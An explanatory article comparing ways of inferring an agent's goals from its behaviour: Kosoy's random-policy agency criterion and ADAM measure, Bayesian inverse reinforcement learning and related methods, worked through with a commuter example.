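# Inferring Goals from Behaviour: The Random-Policy Agency Criterion Compared with Bayesian and Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning

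## The problem of inferring a goal from behaviour

Inferring a goal from behaviour means working out what an agent wants from what it does. Economists do this when they estimate people's preferences from their choices over time. Roboticists do it when a machine learns a task from human demonstrations, and some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, hope that an AI could learn its user's values in the same way. In machine learning the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL starts from observed behaviour and searches for the reward, a numerical score for each step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it.

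Many reward functions fit any behaviour, so a method of goal inference needs a way to choose among them. Bayesian and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are two established ways. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed another, the random-policy criterion, which compares the agent with policies drawn at random.

### Policies, utilities and values

A commuter can drive to work by the motorway or by a back road. The motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed, and the back road always takes 30. The motorway is jammed one morning in five. Before she sets out, the commuter hears a traffic report that is always right.

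A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a distribution over actions, after every history. A history is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. On a single morning, only the traffic report comes before the choice, so a deterministic policy assigns one road to "clear" and one to "jam", and there are four such policies. We write π* for the observed agent's policy.

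A *utility function* U assigns a number to a whole history. If the commuter cares only about time, U is minus the number of minutes she spends on the road. The *environment belief* ζ is the probabilistic model of the world under which one evaluates policies; here it contains the travel times, the frequency of jams and the accuracy of the report. The *value* of a policy is its expected utility, a sum over histories h that weights the utility of each by its probability:

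V_U(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ζ) · U(h)

For the four policies the sums come out as follows.

| Policy | Minutes when clear (4 in 5) | Minutes when jammed (1 in 5) | V_U(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway unless the report is "jam" | 20 | 30 | −22 |
| Always the motorway | 20 | 50 | −26 |
| Always the back road | 30 | 30 | −30 |
| Motorway only if the report is "jam" | 30 | 50 | −34 |

A policy is *optimal* for U if no other policy has a higher value, so a commuter who cares only about time should follow the report. Which policy is optimal depends on ζ as well as on U. Suppose she thinks the report is worthless and expects a jam with probability p. The motorway then takes 20 + 30p minutes on average, which is more than 30 when p exceeds one third, and "always the back road" is then optimal for saving time. An observer who sees her on the back road every morning can't tell from the driving alone whether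 she dislikes motorways or distrusts the report.

For behaviour that goes on over many steps the usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving to each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *reward function* r(s, a) scores a single step, in which the agent takes action a in state s. Its discounted sum is a utility function:

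U(h) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

The transition probabilities are part of ζ. If the commuter's state is the morning's report, her reward is minus the minutes she travels, and γ is 0.9, then always following the report has a value of −22 / (1 − 0.9) = −220. Some utility functions cannot be written as a discounted sum of rewards that depend only on the current state and action. For example, a bonus for using both roads at least once in a week also depends on past mornings, so the state would have to include a memory of them. An MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and most work on IRL considers only such policies.

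### The inverse problem, and why anyone would want it solved

Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 1998. Andrew Ng and Russell gave it its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they describe it as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". The observer knows everything about the MDP except the reward, and knows the agent's policy either completely or through a finite set of recorded trajectories. The task is to find a reward function for which that policy is optimal. Ng and Russell characterised the full set of such rewards, then derived two algorithms for a known policy and one for the more realistic case of recorded trajectories.

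This inference depends heavily on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal. Real commuters miss the turn or forget to switch on the radio, and if the assumption is applied strictly, a single lapse can rule out the true reward. Later methods relax the assumption.

It would often be easier to train a system to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state than to infer what the actions were for. But Arora and Doshi, following Russell, point out that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function still applies. Suppose the city widens the motorway so that it never jams and always takes 15 minutes. A copy of the back-road commuter would stay on the back road. An observer who knew her goal would predict that she switches if she wants to save time and stays if she likes the scenery.

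Economists rely on this kind of prediction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that economists could not estimate the effect of a cut directly from past data. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed how people with those preferences would behave under other rates. They found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by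 16 to 24 percent.

The other reason to infer the goal is to do better than the demonstrator, since a copy reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, describes "superimitation", in which a system receives another agent's policy and pursues the same goals significantly better. Kosoy contrasts this with mainstream IRL, which usually aims at behaviour that is as good as the demonstrator's, or better only because it is less noisy.

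### Two degenerate answers

Some solutions to the IRL problem as stated are correct but useless, such as a constant reward. If every step earns the same amount c, every history has utility c / (1 − γ), so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. For example, a commuter whose reward is always zero has no reason to avoid the back road. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing this difficulty.

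Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies, which a constant reward does not do at all. A constant reward also satisfies the basic constraints in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which deals with several imperfect demonstrators. To choose among the rewards that meet those constraints, the paper takes a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators and maximises the gap in return between the demonstrators and the baseline.

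The other degenerate answer is harder to rule out. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), write it as a reward of 1 whenever the agent does exactly what the observed policy π* does in that state, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, π* collects 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the most that any policy could collect, and a policy that departs from π* in any state it reaches collects less. The same construction works for utility functions over whole histories. A *contrived utility function* rewards exactly the observed behaviour in this way. One can be built for any policy, and as Kosoy notes, it makes that policy optimal whatever the agent believes about the world.

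Preferring utility functions that sharply separate π* from other policies does not rule out the contrived one, because it separates π* from every rival. The contrived function only restates the behaviour as a goal, so it serves neither of the purposes for inferring one. It still rewards the commuter for taking the back road after the city widens the motorway, and it leaves no room to improve on the demonstrator, who already has the maximum score.

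The problem remains even if the observer doesn't assume that the commuter acts optimally. Suppose she takes the back road on nine mornings out of ten, and the observer models her as a *Boltzmann demonstrator*, an agent that chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly she favours better actions. Give the back road a reward of log 0.9 and the motorway a reward of log 0.1, and let β be 1. Today's choice of road doesn't affect tomorrow's traffic, so only these rewards matter, and the model predicts the back road with probability exactly 0.9. Rawat and Rust show that the logarithm of the policy works as a reward in general, in models where the agent's choices follow this exponential form and its values account for the randomness of its own future choices. They call this reward a trivial estimator, which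 fits the data perfectly but generally differs from the true reward.

*Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that for many systems one can reverse-engineer a utility function that the system maximises. Calling something a utility maximiser therefore predicts very little unless one adds a notion of complexity.

### Description complexity and the simplicity prior

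The *description complexity* K of an object, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. *Algorithmic information theory* (Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with two 64-bit strings. One is "01" repeated 32 times, which has a short description. The other looks irregular and presumably has no description much shorter than itself. The definition extends to pairs, functions and other objects, including policies and utility functions, given a fixed way to encode them as strings.

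The length of a program depends on the programming language. But one can write a translator between any two general-purpose languages A and B, and its length limits how much the choice of language matters, so K in A and K in B differ by at most a constant c that is the same for every object. This is the invariance theorem. Its guarantee is limited because c can be arbitrarily large if the language is contrived enough. The bound also applies to each object separately, so the difference in complexity between two utility functions can shift by as much as 2c. If U₁ is 20 bits simpler than U₂ in one language, it is certain to remain simpler in another only if c is below 10.

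A *simplicity prior* gives an object a weight of about 2^−K before any evidence, so each extra bit of description halves the weight. With a suitable convention for programs, these weights add up to no more than 1. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) gives a second way to get nearly the same numbers. If a universal computer runs a program made of coin flips, the probability that it outputs the object equals 2^−K up to a constant factor. Adding a constant to K divides the prior by a constant factor, so a difference of ten bits changes the prior by a factor of 1,024. No algorithm can compute K exactly for every object, so any practical use of the prior has to approximate K.

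Such a prior penalises a contrived utility function for its complexity, which is K(π*) up to a constant. This is because a program for the function needs little more than a program for π* and a comparison, and one can recover π* from the function by looking up which actions it rewards. Suppose the commuter distinguishes 1,000 situations by weather, weekday and so on. There are 2^1000 ways to assign one of two roads to each situation, and fewer than one in a thousand of these policies has a program shorter than 990 bits. For a typical policy, the contrived function is therefore very complex, while "minus the minutes" is as simple as before.

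The contrived function for "always the back road" is simple, and it may even be right, since some people do like a particular road. If π* is optimal for some simple U, a program can compute π* by searching for the best policy under U and ζ, so the complexity of the contrived function is at most about K(U) + K(ζ). Kosoy argues that a complexity penalty will still typically exclude the contrived function when the agent is good at pursuing its goal, whereas Mindermann and Armstrong prove that simplicity alone cannot recover the preferences of an agent whose degree of rationality is unknown.

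### What a method has to supply

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a utility function given the observed behaviour is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood, which is the probability of the behaviour given that utility function. Hutter and colleagues remark that in many inference problems the likelihood is easy to compute and the prior is the conceptually harder part. When inferring goals, the likelihood is hard too. Knowing that a driver wants to save time doesn't give us the probability that she takes a particular route without an assumption about how she chooses routes. Mindermann and Armstrong state formally that the likelihood of a policy given a reward is undefined without some distribution over the ways an agent might plan.

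So a method of goal inference must supply a prior over utility functions and a rule for how well a utility function accounts for behaviour. Suppose "save time" takes 40 bits to describe and "take the back road" takes 43. A simplicity prior then favours saving time by 8 to 1. The commuter takes the back road every morning, and the observer is sure that she believes the traffic report. A rule that accepts only optimal behaviour excludes saving time, because −30 is worse than −22. A less strict rule might make her behaviour 20 times as probable if she likes the back road as if she wants to save time, and the odds would then be 5 to 2 for liking the back road. If the rule made it only 4 times as probable, the odds would be 2 to 1 for saving time. A method that just returns the best-fitting reward from a fixed family also has a prior, in effect, which gives equal weight to every reward in the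 family and none to any outside it.

The methods differ most in their rule of fit:

- Under the random-policy criterion, a utility function accounts for the behaviour better the more rarely a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well by it as the observed agent does.
- In Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, a reward accounts for the behaviour to the extent that a Boltzmann demonstrator with that reward would probably have taken the observed actions.
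- In maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, a reward accounts for the behaviour if an agent that acts on it, and is otherwise as random as possible, accumulates the same average amounts of certain features, such as minutes or tolls, as the demonstrator.

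## The random-policy criterion of agency

The random-policy criterion began as an attempt to tell, from a policy alone, whether it pursues any goal, a question that comes before inferring which goal it pursues. Any behaviour, even a rock's, is optimal for some contrived utility function. Kosoy looked for a measure under which such utility functions don't count as evidence of a goal, and has published several versions. In all of them, a policy counts as good at a goal to the extent that it is hard to find another policy that does as well.

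### The shortest policy that does as well

Kosoy rejects as empty the simplest definition of a goal-directed policy, which requires only that the policy be optimal for some utility function under some belief about the environment. The problem is that both the utility function and the belief can be contrived. For example, if the commuter is certain that she will die on any morning when she breaks her habits, those habits are optimal for almost any goal that requires her to stay alive.

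Kosoy's first version therefore subtracts a penalty for each. Call a policy π a *rival* of π* under U if V_U(π) is at least V_U(π*), so that π* is always one of its own rivals. The observed policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least n bits if there are some U and ζ for which every rival π satisfies

K(π) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + n

Here ζ₀ is a standard simplicity prior over environments, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the relative entropy, which measures in bits how far ζ departs from ζ₀. The relative entropy is zero when ζ equals ζ₀. It is infinite when ζ rules out something that ζ₀ allows, so the commuter's certainty of death cannot make her habits look intelligent. If ζ equals ζ₀, the goal takes 40 bits to describe, and the shortest policy that does as well as the agent takes 300 bits, then the agent has at least 260 bits of goal-directed intelligence.

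The criterion has a problem when a short program can compute the environment belief. As in the previous section, a program of about K(U) + K(ζ) bits can then search for the best policy, which is a rival to every other policy because it does at least as well. If the goal takes 40 bits and the belief takes 60, a program of about 100 bits matches any agent, however capable, so no bits are left after subtracting those for the goal and the belief.

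Kosoy's first remedy was to penalize computation as well as length. She replaced K with a measure C, a weighted sum of five terms: the length of the program, the time and memory it needs to work out the policy in advance, and the time and memory it needs to carry the policy out. The times enter as logarithms, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing the n bits into the program. The search program is still short, but its long running time now raises its complexity.

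She at first believed that the measure made no sense without this penalty, but later corrected herself. If ζ₀ is the *Solomonoff prior*, a mixture of all computable environments that gives simpler ones more weight, no program can calculate it exactly, so the short search program does not exist. A policy that no computable policy can match has infinite goal-directed intelligence and must itself be uncomputable.

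### Policies drawn at random

Kosoy remarked that for a fixed U and ζ, her measure is essentially the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's "optimization power". Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened. If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good, the optimization power is 10 bits. Kosoy treats the policy as the outcome and gives each policy a weight of 2^−C, so that policies which are short and need little computation count for more.

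The word "essentially" covers one difference. Optimization power depends on the total weight of all the rivals, whereas the first version depends only on the cheapest. The next version uses the total. It belongs to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, in which the agent is a program running somewhere in the universe. For a program G that implements the policy G*, they define

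g = −log Pr_{π∼ξ} [ L(π) ≤ L(G*) ]

where L is the expected loss under ζ, so lower is better. The comparison policies come at random from ξ, the *baseline policy distribution*. Before one can calculate L in this theory, a construction called the bridge transform has to establish which programs the universe is running, but the comparison works without that machinery. With value in place of loss and logarithms to base 2, it becomes

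T_U = Pr_{π∼ξ} [ V_U(π) ≥ V_U(π*) ]  and  g = −log₂ T_U

T_U is the *tail probability*. Under the *random-policy criterion*, π* is agentic with respect to U to degree g, measured in bits. Each additional bit halves the proportion of random policies that do at least as well as π* under U.

The commuter of the previous section has four policies. Suppose each has probability 1/4 and U is minus the minutes on the road. If she follows the traffic report, only her own policy does at least as well, so T_U is 1/4 and g is 2 bits. If she always takes the motorway, two policies do at least as well, counting her own, and g is 1 bit. If she always takes the back road, three do, and g is about 0.4 bits. If she does the opposite of what the report suggests, all four do, and g is zero. The minutes affect g only through how they rank the policies.

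The score also depends on the baseline. If the two constant policies each have probability 3/8, because they are simpler, and the other two each have 1/8, following the report now scores 3 bits and "always the back road" drops to 0.2.

Larger problems allow much higher scores. Suppose the commuter distinguishes 1,000 situations, all equally common, and in each of them one road is faster by the same number of minutes. If all 2^1000 policies are equally likely and she always picks the faster road, she scores 1,000 bits. If she picks it in 900 situations, she scores about 535 bits, because a random policy has a chance of about 2^−535 of getting 900 or more right. If she picks it in 500, the average for a random policy, she scores about 1 bit.

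The criterion rules out the constant reward because it counts ties as doing as well. Every policy has the same value under that reward, so T_U is 1 and g is 0 for any agent.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for ξ. Such a prior gives the observed policy π* a weight of at least about 2^−K(π*). Because π* counts among the policies that do at least as well as itself, T_U can't be smaller than that weight. The score g is therefore at most K(π*), up to a constant, whatever the goal. For example, a commuter who takes the back road every day can score no more than the few bits needed to describe that policy, even if she loves the view.

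### The Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure

Kosoy's 2023 *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the lack of a "descriptive" theory of agents as a key problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, maximises expected utility under the Solomonoff prior, but its utility function is given in advance. Kosoy wants to be able to examine any system, such as a human being or an accidental product of evolution or machine learning, and tell whether it is an agent and of what kind.

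An earlier measure, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores a policy by its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. Kosoy objects that the measure treats the reward as given, as part of the agent's observations. She also objects that the score depends on which universal Turing machine (roughly, which programming language) is used to measure simplicity, and that no counterpart of the invariance theorem limits how much the score can differ between machines. For some machines, the top-scoring agent would repeat one action forever because any other action might lead to permanently low reward.

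Kosoy's alternative is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). Let M be a universal Turing machine, ζ_M the Solomonoff prior that it defines, and V_{U,M} the value under U and ζ_M. Writing A for the measure,

A(π*) = sup_{U,M} [ min { K(π) : V_{U,M}(π) ≥ V_{U,M}(π*) } − K(U, M) ]

For a goal U and a machine M, one takes the length of the shortest policy that does as well as π* and subtracts the length of the shortest joint description of U and M. A(π*) is the largest result over all choices of U and M, or the limit that the results approach. The search includes M because it represents the agent's beliefs, and the agent may find different things simple than the observer does. The first term is large only if the agent is good at pursuing U, and the second penalises complicated interpretations.

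Kosoy lists four properties:

- The measure is infinite for AIXI, because no computable policy does as well.
- For any computable policy it is at most K(π*), up to a constant. One can read it as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.
- For every n there is a computable policy with at least n bits of agency, in which nearly the whole description contributes.
- Measuring complexity with a different universal machine changes the result by at most a constant.

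She also gives two variants. Both replace the shortest rival with the tail probability, which now depends on M as well as U:

A′(π*) = sup_{U,M} [ log (1 / T_{U,M}) − K(U, M) ]

A″(π*) = log E_{(U,M)∼ψ} [ 1 / T_{U,M} ]

The baseline ξ is a Solomonoff prior over policies, and ψ is one over pairs of goals and machines.

| Measure | What counts about the rivals | What counts about the goals |
|---|---|---|
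| A (ADAM) | Length of the shortest | Best single goal |
| A′ | Total probability under ξ | Best single goal |
| A″ | Total probability under ξ | Average over all goals, weighted by simplicity |

A′ is the random-policy criterion with the complexity of the interpretation subtracted. It can't exceed A by more than a constant. If the shortest rival has 20 bits, it alone contributes about 2^−20 to the tail probability, so the negative logarithm of that probability is at most about 20. Other rivals can only lower this value. Another 1,023 rivals of 30 bits each would bring the total probability to about 2^−19 and lower the value by one bit, while a million of them would lower it by about ten. A′ also can't exceed A″ by more than a constant, because the average in A″ already includes the best goal, with a weight of about 2^−K(U,M).

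Whether the three measures always agree up to a constant is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers A, for a technical reason. She knows that policies with at least n bits of agency exist under all three measures, but she knows only for A that nearly the whole description of such a policy can count towards its agency.

Under ADAM, a short program without random input cannot output a highly agentic policy, because the policy's description complexity, and so its agency, is at most about the program's length. A program with random input can easily output a complex policy, but Kosoy expects most such policies to be unagentic. She conjectures that their expected agency is also at most about the program's length. She also asks how agentic a policy can be if it runs on a machine with n internal states. Such a policy has a description of order n log n bits, which limits its agency, but it is unknown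 whether any policy comes close to that limit.

### From a measure of agency to an inferred goal

ADAM searches over goals in order to score a policy, so it also yields a goal: the U at which the score is highest. For simplicity Kosoy begins with the case in which the observer knows the agent's environment belief ζ. The candidates are then all the utility functions for which

min { K(π) : V_U(π) ≥ V_U(π*) } − K(U)

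reaches its maximum or comes close. In the random-policy version, the first term becomes g and the observer ranks utility functions by g − K(U).

*PreDCA*, an essay that summarises a talk by Kosoy, turns the ranking into probabilities. The name stands for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, a proposed design for an AI that works out which agent is its user, infers that agent's utility function and then maximises it. The inference rule is

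Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) / T_U

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Since 1/T_U equals 2^g, the weight on the right is 2^(g − K(U)), so the most probable utility function is also the one with the highest g − K(U). One extra bit of score doubles the probability. The rule has the shape of Bayes' rule with a simplicity prior, and 1/T_U stands where the likelihood would be. (The essay explains T_U in words as the probability that a random policy does worse than the agent. Its formula has this the right way round: the random policy does at least as well.)

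Suppose the observer knows that the commuter who uses the back road every morning trusts the traffic report. As before, the simplicity prior favours "save time" over "take the back road" by 8 to 1. If the four policies are equally likely, T_U is 3/4 for "save time" and 1/4 for "take the back road". Her behaviour therefore favours "take the back road" by 3 to 1, but combined with the prior, the odds still favour "save time" by 8 to 3.

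With only four policies, her consistency is weak evidence. If she instead distinguishes ten equally common situations, in two of which the motorway is jammed, there are 1,024 policies. Only one always takes the back road, while 89 percent save at least as much time as hers. Her behaviour then favours the hypothesis that she likes the back road by about 913 to 1, which outweighs the prior and gives posterior odds of about 114 to 1.

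The design in *PreDCA* also uses the score to identify agents. Infinitely many programs could have produced the behaviour that the AI attributes to its user, and the AI would select the one with the highest g − K(U). It would then discard candidates whose g lies outside the range expected of a human, in the hope of excluding superintelligent impostors.

Kosoy does not expect the inferred goal to be stable for every policy. Changing the universal machine used to measure K shifts each score by a bounded amount, which can reorder goals with similar scores. She writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock". She hopes for more stability when the agency score is very high, though her first conjecture about uniqueness was false as stated.

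### Why a contrived utility function scores about zero

With a simplicity prior as the baseline, a contrived utility function gives the agent the best possible value of g but no net gain, because the function's description is about as long as that of the policy it rewards.

1. Under the contrived function, only a policy that acts exactly as π* does, in every situation it can reach, gets the maximum value. These policies are the only rivals.
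2. The baseline gives them a total weight of at least about 2^−K(π*), because π* is among them. So g is at most K(π*), up to a constant.
3. The complexity of the contrived function, as the previous section explained, is also K(π*), up to a constant.
4. The score g − K(U) is therefore at most K(π*) − K(π*), which is zero, up to a constant.

If the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, the contrived function gains at most about 1,000 bits for fit and loses about 1,000 bits for complexity. *PreDCA* gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being exactly that table, but a utility function that rewards this has to contain a complete description of the table.

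In a discussion of the first version, a commenter objected to Kosoy that every policy seems to maximise some contrived reward function that is barely more complex than the policy itself. Kosoy replied that such a reward function is about as complex as the policy, so the policy's intelligence on her measure is about zero. To count as intelligent, a policy must be much more complex than the goal that explains it.

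The commenter still objected that any compression of the reward function carries over to the policy through the wrapper, and asked how the policy could ever be much more complex than the reward. Kosoy replied that it never can be for the contrived reward but can be for other rewards, which is why her framework favours them.

That answers the objection as the commenter put it. The goal "minus the minutes on the road" doesn't list which road to take when, though a policy that does well by it may need a long list. But the reply doesn't establish how often a real agent has a goal that is so much simpler than its policy. If every other utility function scores below zero, the contrived one may still rank first, and an observer who simply picked the top-ranked function would ascribe to a rock the goal of doing what it does, so the observer also has to check that the top score is well above zero.

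The second step of the calculation also depends on a baseline that favours simple policies. Another commenter asked what would happen if all sequences of actions were equally likely, and suspected that if a person's brain took fewer bits to specify than the number of actions, the inferred goal would be to act exactly as that brain does. This can happen with the commuter who picks the faster road in 900 of 1,000 situations. Suppose that the traffic pattern takes 60 bits to describe and "save time" takes 40, so a program of about 100 bits finds the faster road every time. If her 100 mistakes all come from one habit that takes another 10 bits to describe, K(π*) is about 110.

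| Baseline | Score of "save time" | Score of the contrived function |
|---|---|---|
| All policies equally likely | 535 − 40 = 495 | 1,000 − 110 = 890 |
| Simplicity prior | At most 100 − 40 = 60 | About 110 − 110 = 0 |

With all policies equally likely, the contrived function scores 395 bits higher than saving time because her mistakes follow a pattern. If they followed no pattern, listing them would take about 465 bits, the contrived function's score would fall to about 435 bits, and saving time would score higher. People's mistakes often follow patterns, so this baseline is a poor choice for inferring what people want.

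The simplicity prior gives the right answer here, but by a smaller margin and only if there are no shortcuts. A 50-bit rule of thumb that picked the faster road in 900 situations would cut the score of "save time" to at most 10, and a 30-bit rule would push it below zero. Even without shortcuts, the score can't exceed the 60 bits of the traffic pattern, because the search program matches any agent. The same problem led Kosoy to penalize computation in her first version. ADAM avoids it by using the Solomonoff prior, which makes ADAM uncomputable.

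In 2023, Kosoy called the definition of ADAM tentative and expected to replace its ingredients with versions that account for limits on computation. The proposal has not changed since. In her later notes on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she renames infra-Bayesian physicalism and the alignment design that grew out of PreDCA, but leaves open the question about the measure's variants.

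## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian IRL uses an ordinary likelihood where the inference rule in *PreDCA* has 1/T_U. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) motivates the method with a four-state MDP in which a high reward at any one of three states would explain the demonstrator's policy. The method computes how probable each of these rewards is instead of picking one.

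### From prior to posterior

The method starts with a prior P(r) over reward functions. It then needs the *optimal action value* Q*(s, a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

The demonstrator is a Boltzmann demonstrator with these values, so the probability of an action is

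P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

The posterior multiplies the prior by one such factor for each observed state and action:

P(r | data) ∝ P(r) · Π_t P(a_t | s_t, r)

Suppose the commuter wants to save time and β is 0.1 per minute. Today's road doesn't affect tomorrow's traffic, so the gap between the two roads' Q* values is just the difference in today's travel times. On a clear morning the motorway is 10 minutes faster, and she takes the back road with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27 percent. On a jammed morning the motorway is 20 minutes slower, and she takes it with probability 12 percent. If β were 1 per minute, she would take the back road on about one in 22,000 clear mornings.

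Using β therefore assumes that mistakes are rarer the more value they lose, at a rate that is the same in every state, and that each mistake is independent of the others. In this model, the demonstrator knows how the environment works and can calculate Q* perfectly. Only the final choice is noisy, and Q* doesn't account for mistakes the demonstrator will make later. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the policy doesn't change over time and that the demonstrator isn't experimenting. If a commuter misses the same turn every day out of habit, her mistakes aren't independent, but the method still counts each one as new evidence that she prefers the other road.

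Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most work in the field takes β as known. Yet its value can determine which reward the observer infers. Suppose the commuter takes the back road on ten mornings, two of them jammed, and the observer considers two rewards. She may want to save time, or she may value taking the back road as much as saving ten minutes. The prior favours saving time by 8 to 1, as before.

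| β per minute | Likelihood ratio for liking the back road | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 2,050 to 1 | 257 to 1 for liking the back road |
| 0.01 | About 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 for saving time |

With the lower β, the observer expects her to choose almost at random regardless of what she wants, so ten mornings reveal little about her preferences. The size of the liking also matters, because a liking worth one minute would predict different behaviour from one worth ten. Under the random-policy criterion, a utility function affects the score only through how it ranks policies.

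Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior omits the sum over alternative actions, although that sum depends on the reward function. Adding a constant c to the reward in every state raises every Q* by c / (1 − γ), so their formula favours reward functions that are high everywhere, even though the added constant doesn't affect any choice. Later papers include the sum, so the constant cancels.

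### Choosing a reward or a policy

Which estimate of the reward to take from the posterior depends on the purpose. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, and the posterior median minimises expected absolute error. One could also take the most probable reward, but Ramachandran and Amir warn that the posterior typically has several separate peaks, in which case the highest one isn't representative.

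They prove that, if the aim is to act on the demonstrator's behalf, the best policy on average is the one that is optimal for the mean reward. This can differ from the best policy for the most probable reward. Suppose a navigation system gives 60 percent probability to "she wants to save time" and 40 percent to "she prefers the back road by the equivalent of 20 minutes saved". On a clear morning, the motorway is 10 minutes faster, so it is the better route under the most probable reward. But its expected advantage is 0.6 × 10 = 6 minutes and the back road's is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the system should choose the back road.

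The posterior mean is enough for this purpose. The rest of the posterior is useful for avoiding bad outcomes or deciding what to ask the demonstrator next. A single best reward doesn't show whether other rewards explain the behaviour nearly as well, and more data doesn't always rule them out.

### How much depends on the prior

Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors:

- A uniform prior within fixed limits, for an observer who knows nothing about the reward.
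- A Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero, for problems in which most states have negligible rewards.
- A beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range, for planning problems in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones.

If the demonstrator's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the reward that is most probable in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a Laplacian prior.

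As observations accumulate, the prior has less effect on the relative probability of rewards that predict different choices. If two rewards predict the same choices, their relative probability never changes from its prior value. It also changes little if the rewards differ only in parts of the environment that the demonstrator never visits or takes into account.

All three priors treat each state's reward separately. They can favour a reward for being small or sparse, but not for following a short rule. If the reward may depend on the action, the contrived reward is about as probable under such a prior as any other pattern of ones and zeros, and it predicts the behaviour well. Bayesian IRL allows a simplicity prior instead, but the standard method doesn't include one.

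### The original experiments

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two kinds of demonstrator. One learned by trial and error, but they stopped it before it reached the optimal policy. The other maximised its reward over a limited number of future steps. Neither was a Boltzmann demonstrator, and the method used a uniform prior although the rewards were Gaussian, so the test data did not come from the model the method assumes.

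Ramachandran and Amir compared Bayesian IRL with Ng and Russell's algorithm by measuring how far the inferred reward was from the true one and how much value the resulting policy lost under the true reward. Bayesian IRL did substantially better on both, though the paper shows this only in graphs. In a 16-state MDP, rewards sampled from the posterior also looked much like the set of true rewards that had produced the same trajectory.

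A further experiment compared priors in simulated adventure games, in which an agent explored a dungeon with treasure, guards and traps. Whether a door is locked makes no difference once the agent has the treasure, so neighbouring states often have related rewards. A prior that links neighbouring states, taken from a model of magnetism, gave more accurate estimates of the rewards than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

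### Agents and devices

Bayesian IRL assumes that the observed system is pursuing a reward, so it returns a posterior over reward functions even when the system is a falling stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) adds the hypothesis that the system has no goal. The paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and by its beliefs and desires. A stone's parabola is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. For the neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is short.

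A *device*, in their terms, is a rule that maps the history of inputs and outputs directly to a distribution over the next output. An *agent* is a system that one describes by the function it optimises. Both descriptions assign a probability to the observed actions. The observer averages over all devices to get M_d and over all goals to get M_g, and gives the two hypotheses equal prior weight. The probability that the system is an agent is then

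P(agent | data) = M_g(data) / (M_d(data) + M_g(data))

The agent model uses an *ε-greedy* demonstrator instead of a Boltzmann one. The demonstrator takes an optimal action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. This model is cruder, because a disastrous mistake is as probable as a trivial one, but a simple formula can average over every value of ε, so there is no need to assume one. Suppose there are four actions, one of which is best at each of ten steps. Under that goal, the sequence with the best action at every step has probability 1/11, and a sequence with one particular mistake has probability 1/330. Choosing actions at random would produce either sequence with a probability of about one in a million.

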